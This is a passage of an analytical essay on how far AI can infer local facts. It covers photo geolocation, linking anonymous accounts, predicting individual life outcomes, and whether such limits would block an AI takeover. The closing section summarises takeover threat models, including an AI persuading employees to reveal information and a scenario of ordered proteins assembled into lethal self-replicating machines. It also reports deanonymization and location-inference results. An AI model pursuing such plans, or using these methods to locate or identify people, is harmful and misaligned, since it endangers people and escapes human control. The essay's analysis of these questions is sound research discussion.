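| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but about 110 miles from the spot |
| Student's dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
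| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong in northern Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and a circle with a radius of 8 km covers about 200 square kilometres. Narrowing the rocks' location from anywhere on land to that circle would therefore provide more than 19 bits of information. For the plain, o3 got only as far as the Llano Estacado, a region of roughly 300 by 100 miles, which provides about 11 bits. Its attempt to be more specific failed, probably because one part of the region looks much like another.

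The dorm room photo contained more information about when it was taken than where. o3 dated it to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it around 2005. o3's answer presented Ohio State as a guess, an example of a large American campus.

For the river picture, o3 ranked the Mekong, the correct river, only fourth. It had treated the picture as recent, and the lower Mekong has recently looked less brown because dams upstream now trap silt. When Alexander ran the test again and added that the picture dated from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first, although it picked a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

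The house is the most instructive failure because the picture was full of detail. o3 put the chance that the house was in the Minneapolis area at about 70%, and the chance that it was in Michigan or neighbouring Ontario at about 10%. Alexander looked up the street in Minnesota and found it uncannily similar to his old one. American suburbs of the same age can look so alike that a picture taken in one could almost as easily have been taken in another. A better reasoner might tell the two streets apart by small details of the kerbs or power lines, but only if the streets differed in something the picture showed.

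Alexander concluded that o3 was using clues that people can understand, such as vegetation and rock, and that it could not locate a picture that had none. A reader suggested that it was best at places tourists photograph. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander thought this fitted with o3 needing three guesses to identify a picture of Mount Olympus. The Nepal result may therefore depend a good deal on the many other hikers who have published pictures of the same rocks.

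### Comparisons with the best human players

Six pictures are too few to give an error rate. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a much larger test. Anthropic gave several models 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread across the continents, and asked where each was taken. The models had no search tools and could not see the location tags, which Anthropic used to check the answers. Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups.

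| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it compared the models with GeoGuessr players in an earlier study. The median error in that study was 151 km in the top division (the best 0.01% of players) and 1,714 km in the much lower Gold Division. Based on this comparison, Anthropic described the best models as approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photographs.

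The comparison is rough because the differences between the tests could favour either side. The players could look around and move along the road in Street View, while the models had a single still picture. But people tend to put pictures of interesting places on Flickr, and a GeoGuessr round may start on an empty road. The Flickr pictures were also public, so a model could have seen some of them in training. Anthropic checked this with pictures from after the models' training data ended and found a similar spread of errors, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the result.

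Of three models shown a photograph of a pub called the Stag's Head, only Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both associated the name with a better-known pub in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 settled on Wellington, while Opus 5 hesitated and chose Melbourne. All three had the same image, so the difference came from their prior knowledge and how well they could use the rest of the picture.

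Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, compared models and players on the same locations, using 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points a round, and the usual reconstruction of its formula is

score = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1,492)

where d is the error in kilometres. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 23 models, averaged 4,352 points, the score for an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km.

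Some of that gap came from the test's format. The models could turn, zoom and walk, but only for 40 steps, and many ran out of steps or declined to answer. Opus 4.8 did better when Mao and colleagues stopped it from walking, scoring 4,646 points, equivalent to an error of about 110 km. The human score is also inflated because it always uses the better of two champions' guesses, although the players had only a minute for each round. The 23 models did not include any of the Mythos models that did best in Anthropic's test.

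*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) made a third comparison, in which the task was only to name the right country. It used 500 Street View scenes and three of the world's best players, including the reigning champion, Radu Casapu. The players were right 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, was right 91.2% of the time. Casapu told Georgia Tech (2026), where most of the research took place, that perhaps only a handful of players can still beat the top models and that soon there may be none.

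In the three tests, the strongest models did about as well as the best players and far better than nearly everybody else. This is good evidence that a machine can extract much more from a picture than an ordinary person does, as Yudkowsky's first premise requires, but weaker evidence that machines extract more than the most practised people can.

Talreja and colleagues also asked players and models to explain their answers, and scored each explanation out of 100 for how well it matched an expert's. Experts' explanations scored about 57 on average against each other, and the best model's scored 44. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18 by making up plausible clues, and some small models that had seen the picture did little better. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognise a place from many faint signs at once and produce reasons afterwards,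 some of them invented. If so, a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to the information in the picture, and anyone checking its answer would need other evidence.

### From the region to the exact spot

GeoGuessr scores barely reflect differences of a few kilometres. An error of 5 km earns 4,983 points and an error of 500 metres earns 4,998. For someone trying to find a particular door, reducing the error from 5 km to 500 metres matters more than reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

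Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested this for Bellingcat, an investigative group that locates photographs as part of its work. They used 52 photographs that nobody had published online, some chosen to be difficult. Besides the GeoGuessr score, they used a logarithmic score that gives the same credit for every tenfold reduction in error, whether from 50 km to 5 km or 5 km to 500 metres.

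The best models, from Anthropic and Google, placed more than half of the 52 photographs within 25 km of where they were taken. Several models placed at least 10 within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho found that the models had improved markedly since their 2025 tests, but that none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

Ten out of 52 is 19%, not far from the 23.7% that Mythos Preview scored on Flickr pictures. With so few photographs, a score of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 32%, so the two tests do not contradict each other. They differ mainly in emphasis, since Anthropic compared the typical error with that of other guessers, while Bellingcat compared the answers with what an investigator needs.

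A good regional guess supplies less than half of the information needed to identify a single plot of land. Narrowing a photograph down from all the land on Earth to a circle with a radius of 37 km takes about 15 bits, and picking out one plot of 1,000 square metres inside that circle takes another 22. Features that a whole region shares, such as its plants, road markings and language, can supply the first 15 bits, but the rest have to come from something that distinguishes the plot from its neighbours, such as a street sign or an unusual building that also appears in another picture.

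Models are also less accurate when asked to name a more specific place. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the five models that were best at naming places identified the country in 82% to 89% of cases but the street in only 27% to 45%. There were only 11 questions about streets, of which each model answered three to five correctly, but one would expect streets to be harder to identify than countries.

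Mao and colleagues also asked about things that were out of sight at the start, such as the name on a shop around the corner or the number of some object along a route. No model got more than 35% right. Models that were good at giving the coordinates of their starting point were only slightly more likely to be good at this. The rank correlation was 0.39, and with so few models the true value could be close to zero. The correlation with naming places was higher, at 0.70, perhaps because a model often had to turn or move to find a clue to the name as well. Many of the failures were navigation errors, which better models will probably make less often. But even a better model that knows what shops in Lisbon are usually called would have to go and read the sign to learn the name of the one around the corner.

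In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that neither web search nor longer reasoning reliably improved models' answers when a picture contained few clues. They also found that models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. A superintelligence reasoning from afar would probably also do better in some regions than in others, because the places people publish least about would be the hardest to recognise.

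### A week of posts

Anthropic ran a similar test with text, using a research collection of Twitter posts from 2010 that includes the sender's coordinates for each post. It defined each user's home as the centre of the small area from which they sent the most posts. Six models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 users, without the coordinates, and estimated where each user's home was. The models could also search the web, but a monitor blocked searches that might have found the collection.

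Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km in guessing where users lived, and the weakest of the six models had a median error of 31.3 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. The models could therefore usually tell which city somebody lived in, but an error of 20 km is too large to identify an address, since a circle with that radius can contain millions of people.

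At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic examined how:

| How the model found the home | Users | Share of all 1,697 |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned a hall of residence, venue, street or similar | 95 | 5.6% |
| Dialect, slang, local broadcasters, transit lines, events or teams | 17 | 1.0% |
| Probably luck: the model named the centre of a city and the user lived nearby | 23 | 1.4% |

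People in the first group had more or less written down where they lived, so the models only had to find that and look up the place. Only the second group, 17 people or one user in a hundred, is evidence for the optimists' claim, because no single post gave their location and the models combined general knowledge about how people talk in different places. The 8% counts a success by any of six models, so a single model would do no better and probably worse.

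These messages have been public since 2010, so Anthropic had to rule out the possibility that the models had memorised the answers. It gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 other users from the collection and asked the same question. A model that had memorised which pseudonym went with which place would have answered correctly. None did, and their median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, compared with 677 km for guessing New York for everyone in this group. This is a good check for memorised pseudonyms, but it would not detect a model that had only learned to associate the wording of some posts with a place.

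The six models performed much more similarly here than with photographs, where the largest median error was ten times the smallest. One explanation is that a week of posts contains little more information about a home's location than current models already find. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that its restrictions on searching held the better models back. The results don't show which is correct, so 20 km may not be the best accuracy such posts allow.

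### Matching accounts

Other tests measure whether AI can identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 987 people with profiles on LinkedIn, where members use their real names, and had language models look for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew the right answers because these people had publicly linked their two accounts. They removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test.

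The system could decline to answer, so its results include both precision, the share of its proposed matches that were right, and recall, the share of all true matches that it found. When set to reach 99% precision, the system had a recall of 45.1%. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, had a recall of 0.1% at the same precision.

Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Choosing among 89,000 takes about 6.5 more bits than choosing among 1,000, and most profiles evidently contained that much extra information. For comparison, 33 bits are enough to single out anyone alive. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to a recall of about 27% with 100 million candidates, though that is about a thousand times as many as they tested.

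People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In another test, the system had to match people across different Reddit discussion groups using only what they had said about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These figures probably overstate how well the system would do with strangers. People who link their accounts in public may take less care to keep them separate, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Every person in the main tests also had a matching account among the candidates, which would often be untrue in practice. If π is the share of people who have a match, then

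precision = π × right / (π × right + π × wrong + (1 − π) × false)

where "right" and "wrong" are the shares of people with a match for whom the system proposes the right or the wrong account, and "false" is the share of people without a match for whom it proposes one anyway. Suppose these are 45%, 0.5% and 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If only one person in a hundred has one, precision drops to 47%, and most of the proposed matches are wrong.

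Lermen and colleagues tested an AI system on split Reddit histories and report that it would still find 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to establish that precision. It requires a false-match rate of about one in a million, but the test included only about 5,000 people without a match, so the system must have proposed no match for any of them at that setting. If the actual false-match rate were one in 5,000, such a test would still produce no false matches 37% of the time, but the precision would be only about 4%.

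Even so, the models do far better than earlier methods. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is in cost. Anthropic makes the same point with an account-linking test on invented posts. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read, and Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Some of the invented accounts were linked by so little evidence that a perfect score was probably impossible, and the best model came closest to the highest score Anthropic thought achievable.

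### Choosing among records and stating unrecorded facts

In nearly all of these tests, the right answer was one of a set of candidates that other records already described. The 89,000 forum accounts each had a history of posts. For a photograph of a street in Cape Town, the candidates could be anywhere on Earth, but maps, books and other photographs describe most of them. The model had to find the description that best fitted the fragment. A fragment can identify one candidate only if the records describe something that also appears in the fragment.

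The number of possible answers is a poor measure of how hard a local fact is to infer, because inference depends on whether some available record differs according to the answer. Finding one account among 89,000 takes more than 16 bits, while finding which of the sixteen households keeps the spare key takes only four. But if the files on those households list only ages and occupations, and neither is related to who holds the key, a system that solves the 16-bit problem half the time may do hardly better than chance on the 4-bit one.

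Matching can still help a great deal with facts that seem unrecorded, because it connects a fragment to everything else on file. Suppose a reasoner wants to know who holds the key to a pump house, and has a photograph of the building but doesn't know where it is. Once it has identified the village, it can look for the council's minutes, which may name the key-holder. The sceptics' point that knowledge is scattered across many records is weaker if a machine can easily work out which records belong together. If the council kept no minutes, the reasoner has only the village's other records and whatever it knows about similar places.

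Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, come closer to testing unrecorded facts. They recruited 465 people in the United States who let an app read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photographs. Two language models drew conclusions about each person's life, and the person then rated five of them:

| Rating | Share of conclusions |
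|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat or extremely inaccurate | 30.9% |

Some of the accurate conclusions were recorded on the phone, such as the details of a car insurance policy. Others had to be inferred, such as somebody's religion, which the models worked out from the names of organisations in the contact list. The study does not give separate error rates for the two kinds.

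The system also chose which five conclusions to present, favouring those it rated as likely to be accurate, sensitive and specific. Its 48.8% is therefore not comparable with the 24.4% that Radway and colleagues cite for data brokers, who had to state each person's sex and age group even without good evidence. Vague conclusions were also easier to get right. For example, the system told one participant only that they were a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably had dependants.

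Participants attributed a third of the inaccuracies to wrong assumptions about money, often because the models inferred a person's income from the neighbourhood. This is the same error as in the poverty maps, but on the scale of one person, since an area's average is a poor guide to a resident who differs from it. The study's participants were poorer than Americans in general, so the assumption probably failed more often than it would in a representative group.

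Another 19% of the inaccuracies concerned time. One participant explained that they were no longer involved in something, so the record was out of date. In another 12%, the conclusion was true of someone else. For example, the models inferred from photographs that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the photographs showed the participant's daughter.

Radway and colleagues reasonably regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds, because they used openly available models much weaker than the strongest of 2026 and gave the system only about three minutes and a small part of each phone's contents. A better model with all the photographs would probably have noticed that the rider was a different person. It might also have recognised that a neighbourhood is weak evidence of one resident's income, and given a wide range or no estimate. To correctly infer the income of someone who earns far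 less than their neighbours, it would need a payslip, a message from a bank or other evidence of that person's own finances.

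## Predicting what individual people will do

Many local conditions are facts about people. A plan that needs a spare key may depend on whom the key-holder trusts and whether they would refuse to lend it to a stranger. Unlike a person's current address or income, what they do next month depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Social scientists have tested how well records predict what people will do, often by giving many research teams the same data and comparing their predictions with outcomes the teams had not seen.

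### The Fragile Families Challenge

One of these tests, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Interviewers had visited the families' homes and questioned the parents, the teachers and eventually the children. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams also received the true outcomes for half of the families to train their models on.

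The organisers scored the predictions by R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (outcome − prediction)² / Σ (outcome − average)²

R² compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the training families' average, using families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is proportional to the square root of 1 − R², so the best predictions of grades had 89% of the error of guessing the average for every child. The best predictions of evictions had 97%.

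A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well as the best models. Three of the variables described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The teams used many different techniques, yet even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades.

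The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the carer was married to the child's other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model given only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the best model. Outcomes about other people, such as friends, romantic partners and neighbours, had a median R² of zero.

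Scores that combined several questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. This is because averaging partly cancels out chance differences, as it does in regional estimates of wealth.

### Two kinds of error

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They concentrated on grades and deliberately included many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They split the average squared error into two parts:

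expected squared error = variance among people with identical records + (prediction − true average for those people)²

Both parts are averages over everyone in the population. Lundberg and colleagues call the first part irreducible error, and the second learning error.

Suppose a reasoner wants to predict which villagers will refuse to open the door to a stranger, and has only a list of their ages. Among those over 60, 70% would refuse, but the reasoner gives each of them a 50% chance of refusing. Its average squared error is 0.25. Using the correct figure of 70% would reduce the error to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is learning error, which a better method or data on more villagers could remove. No method that uses only ages can get below 0.21.

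Now suppose the reasoner also learns which of these villagers were burgled last year. Half of them were, and 95% of that half would refuse, compared with 45% of the rest. The lowest possible error falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, so "irreducible" error is irreducible only with a particular set of records. This is the main objection Yan and Rahal (2024) raise in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* to claims that life outcomes are unpredictable. They argue that researchers can't know how much error is truly random until they have measured everything relevant and modelled it perfectly, so a low predictive score only describes current data and methods.

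The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the data ended. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. The model predicted that a boy called Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average was 1.75. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs.

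The survey left out other facts that already existed. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. Hennessey, who had physical fights with her mother, described their relationship as "not very close", the lowest of four options, but other children who chose that option probably did not have such fights.

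These stories are plausible, but they explain the grades in hindsight. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up. Forty families are also too few to show how much of the error each source caused. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because a different detail mattered in each family.

Learning error was probably large too. Even if every variable had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Accurate prediction therefore requires knowing in advance which differences between families matter, and Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that experts know this. A superintelligence that had learned from millions of biographies might know more about it and so predict better from the same 4,242 families, but it still could not learn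 about the basement from records that ended six years earlier.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge to Predict Fertility (PreFer)* (2024) mentions one explanation for the Fragile Families result, which is that a few thousand families are too few for machine learning. The paper introduced a challenge that could test this explanation because it used official records on a whole country. In the challenge, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

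Some teams trained models on about four million people, using registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties that went back to 1995. Others used a survey that asked people about their health, values, relationships and plans, but had known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data. The organisers scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall, here for people who had a child:

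F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model would score 1.

| Model | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, education and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Whether and when the person intends to have a child | – | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model still scored 0.63, slightly above the best register model. The registers contained much useful information, since the best register model scored three times as high as the simple one. But people's statements about their plans added information missing from the registers, and when the researchers removed these statements, the other survey answers could not make up for the loss. Among people with both kinds of data, adding the register model's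 predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source contained information that the other lacked.

Training on more people and using newer methods barely improved the predictions. The register model gained almost nothing from training on more than about 100,000 people. A language model and another neural network that processed each life as a sequence of events both scored 0.57, just below the winning method, which combined many decision trees. The five best register models all failed to predict a child for the same 21% of the people who had one.

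Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from luck in reproduction. They simulated people who all knew whether they wanted a child within three years and acted on it. The only things left to chance were how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. A model given each simulated person's age, partnership and intention scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so luck of this kind accounts for only part of its error. The rest could come from missing data, weak methods, or other kinds of chance, such as a couple separating. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because a model with medical records might predict some of the fertility differences that the simulation leaves to chance.

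### Simulated survey respondents

Another way to measure the value of information about a person is to ask a language model to answer questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then answered a standard social survey and repeated it two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the participants' answers to 150 of the questions.

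| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing a person's demographics improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over guessing the most common answer, and the whole interview added nine more. A fifth of the interview supplied most of that gain, so a model may not need much local data to improve considerably. Some of the improvement came from looking up answers that the interviews stated directly, which they did for about one question in ten, although Park and colleagues had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For about four in ten, the model could infer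 an answer from the interview, such as that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

How often people repeat their own answers is a useful comparison for a model's accuracy, but not an upper limit on it. If somebody answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two of their answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. A superintelligence could therefore do better than 79.5%.

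The interviews did not help predict choices in five games played for real money, in which participants decided things like how much to share or whether to trust another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so their first choices predicted their later ones better than the model did. These games are a more relevant test than survey answers for a plan that depends on whether someone will cooperate, though playing for small stakes is still very different from being asked to hand over a key.

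Researchers and companies call such simulations "digital twins". In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested them on questions further from the data used to build them. The data came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation.

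Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Twins with all 500 answers scored 74.8%, and twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Random answers scored 62.9%. The full twins were somewhat better at ranking people. Their answers correlated with the real participants' answers at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.145 for the demographics-only twins.

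A twin can rank people better without being more accurate. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their similar demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given more data might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second correctly identifies who feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance between people, close to the median result for the Fragile Families outcomes.

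The difference from Park and colleagues' results is probably due in part to the questions. A two-hour conversation about someone's family, work and politics is directly relevant to a general social survey, while answers to personality tests may reveal little about their views on hiring algorithms. The models also differed. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and found no overall improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but they did not test Opus 5.5.

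### Daily movements

Some behaviour is much more regular. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) analysed three months of records showing the nearest phone tower each time one of 45,000 people used their mobile phone. If a typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, their location each hour would have had an entropy of about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Accounting for the order and timing of the visits reduced the entropy to about 0.8 bits.

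Fano's inequality converts this into a limit on accuracy. With 64 places, an error rate of 7% allows for h(0.07) + 0.07 × log₂ 63 ≈ 0.37 + 0.42 = 0.79 bits of uncertainty, so a forecaster could be right at most about 93% of the time. The study did not include a method that reached this limit. Guessing the person's most common place for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night.

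Optimists can fairly cite this as evidence that people's lives contain more order than an outsider would notice, but the forecaster needs three months of a person's own movements to find it. Using only how often the person went to each place, without the order of the visits, lowers the limit to about 30% for a typical user. Each tower also covered about three square kilometres, enough to include a village, so a correct forecast might not show whether the key-holder was at home. *Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* reports that the users were mostly city dwellers and that later estimates varied with the scale and structure of the data.

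A forecast can also score well mainly because things stay as they are. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of the h-index, a measure of a scientist's publications and citations, for which forecasts look accurate largely because the measure accumulates over time. Unusual days are harder to predict. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which used more precise location data on over 400 people, found that visits to new places and to places people went only once did much to limit accuracy. A record of ordinary nights is enough to predict that the key-holder will be at home at three in the morning, but it contains little evidence about what that person would do if a stranger knocked and asked for the key.

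### Weak methods or missing information

An optimist can argue that most of these tests used weak reasoners. The Fragile Families teams worked in 2017, and Cantrell and colleagues used the same kind of standard methods, without language models or TabPFN. Agreement between methods also does not prove that the information is missing. Ophthalmologists agreed that they could not tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but neural networks were later able to.

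The Dutch results are the best evidence for a sceptic. The teams had millions of training cases and used a wide range of methods, including a language model, yet they reached nearly the same score and missed many of the same people. Combining their models did not improve the predictions, but the statements about people's plans did, just as the interviews improved predictions of survey answers. One would expect this pattern if much of the missing information were in people's heads or did not exist yet. The evidence would be stronger if the models had been as capable as those of late 2026, but the teams submitted their predictions in 2024.

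To tell whether weak models or missing information limits the predictions, researchers would have to vary the models and the records independently for the same people, and fix the predictions before the outcomes occur. If much stronger models kept making better predictions from the same records, those records must already have contained the information needed. If the models levelled off at the same score, but all improved when given one recent conversation with each person, missing information would be the better explanation.

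Park and colleagues come close to this design for survey answers. Besides Opus 5.5, they tested Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, after training it on other participants' answers to the same questions:

| Model | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, without this training | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with this training | 62.2% | 75.2% |

Adding the participants' own accounts raised each model's score by 12 or 13 percentage points, while the two models differed by only about two points when given the same data. Better use of the same data still mattered. Without the extra training, Qwen scored 69.0% with the interview and survey answers, nearly four points below Opus and six below its own score after training. With demographics alone, neither model did much better than guessing the most common answer.

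People's choices in the games for money remain unexplained. The choices were fairly stable over two weeks, so something about each person influenced them, but Opus 5.5 could not find it in two hours of conversation. If a later model predicts the choices from the same transcripts, the information was there and Opus missed it. Repeated failures by later models would make it more likely that the transcripts never contained the information, but could not prove it.

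## Acting when some local facts cannot be inferred

An AI that can't tell whether the key-holder would lend out the spare key may not need to know. It could look for another way into the pump house, or choose a plan that doesn't involve the pump. How much an AI seeking power would lose by not knowing local facts therefore depends as much on its plan as on the facts.

### Why sceptics expect takeover plans to fail

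Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, and ask where it would still do little better than people. In tic-tac-toe it couldn't, because people already play almost perfectly. They argue that other tasks have a low ceiling because they are too hard for any mind. Their argument has four premises:

1. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially.
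2. Some uncertainty always remains, because of imperfect measurements, heat and quantum effects.
3. Some of the systems that people care about are chaotic, probably including parts of human behaviour.
4. Intelligence is much less useful to an agent that cannot predict the system it is dealing with.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence might find people hard to manipulate, because it couldn't always predict how somebody would respond to what it said. Their least secure premise is the one about human behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, although single neurons and small neural networks can be.

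They also accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable, except where the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Statistics are enough for some plans. An AI might be confident that about five of a hundred strangers would do it a favour without knowing which ones.

Lee's 2023 essay relies on the claim that important knowledge is spread across millions of heads and private databases. Lee expects many AIs with different owners to share the economy, so no single one takes over. Readers asked why an AI couldn't persuade people to tell it what they know. In the comments at Understanding AI, a defender of the essay replied that it could, but not much faster than a person could, because the facts are scattered in small pieces across an organisation. If a stranger started asking many employees oddly specific questions, the defender argued, the organisation would notice and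 tell them to stop answering. One reader doubted this, given how often large organisations fall for fraudulent emails.

Lee returned to the subject in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an Understanding AI review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book says that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of natural selection. Lee thinks this conflicts with the book's guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, even a superintelligence has to run slow, error-prone experiments. Lee expects the same to be true of battles and elections.

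The review also takes as premises that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and that people could ask rival AIs for advice. Both would count against a takeover even if the AI knew every local fact.

### Why others think the limit matters little

In a list of reasons to expect disaster, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky repeats that much smarter minds could learn from much less evidence than people need. He also sketches a takeover in which an AI orders proteins from one of many online firms and pays or persuades somebody to mix them to obtain microscopic machines that multiply and eventually kill everyone at once.

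This plan requires few local facts, since any of the firms and any willing person would do. It depends much more on the general question of whether a designer could get such machines right with little or no trial and error. A sceptic has better grounds for doubting that step than for asking how the AI would know where somebody keeps a key.

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would spend much of its time waiting for experimental results. They compare it with a shopper who spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse would make the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast, cutting it from three hours to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop remains.

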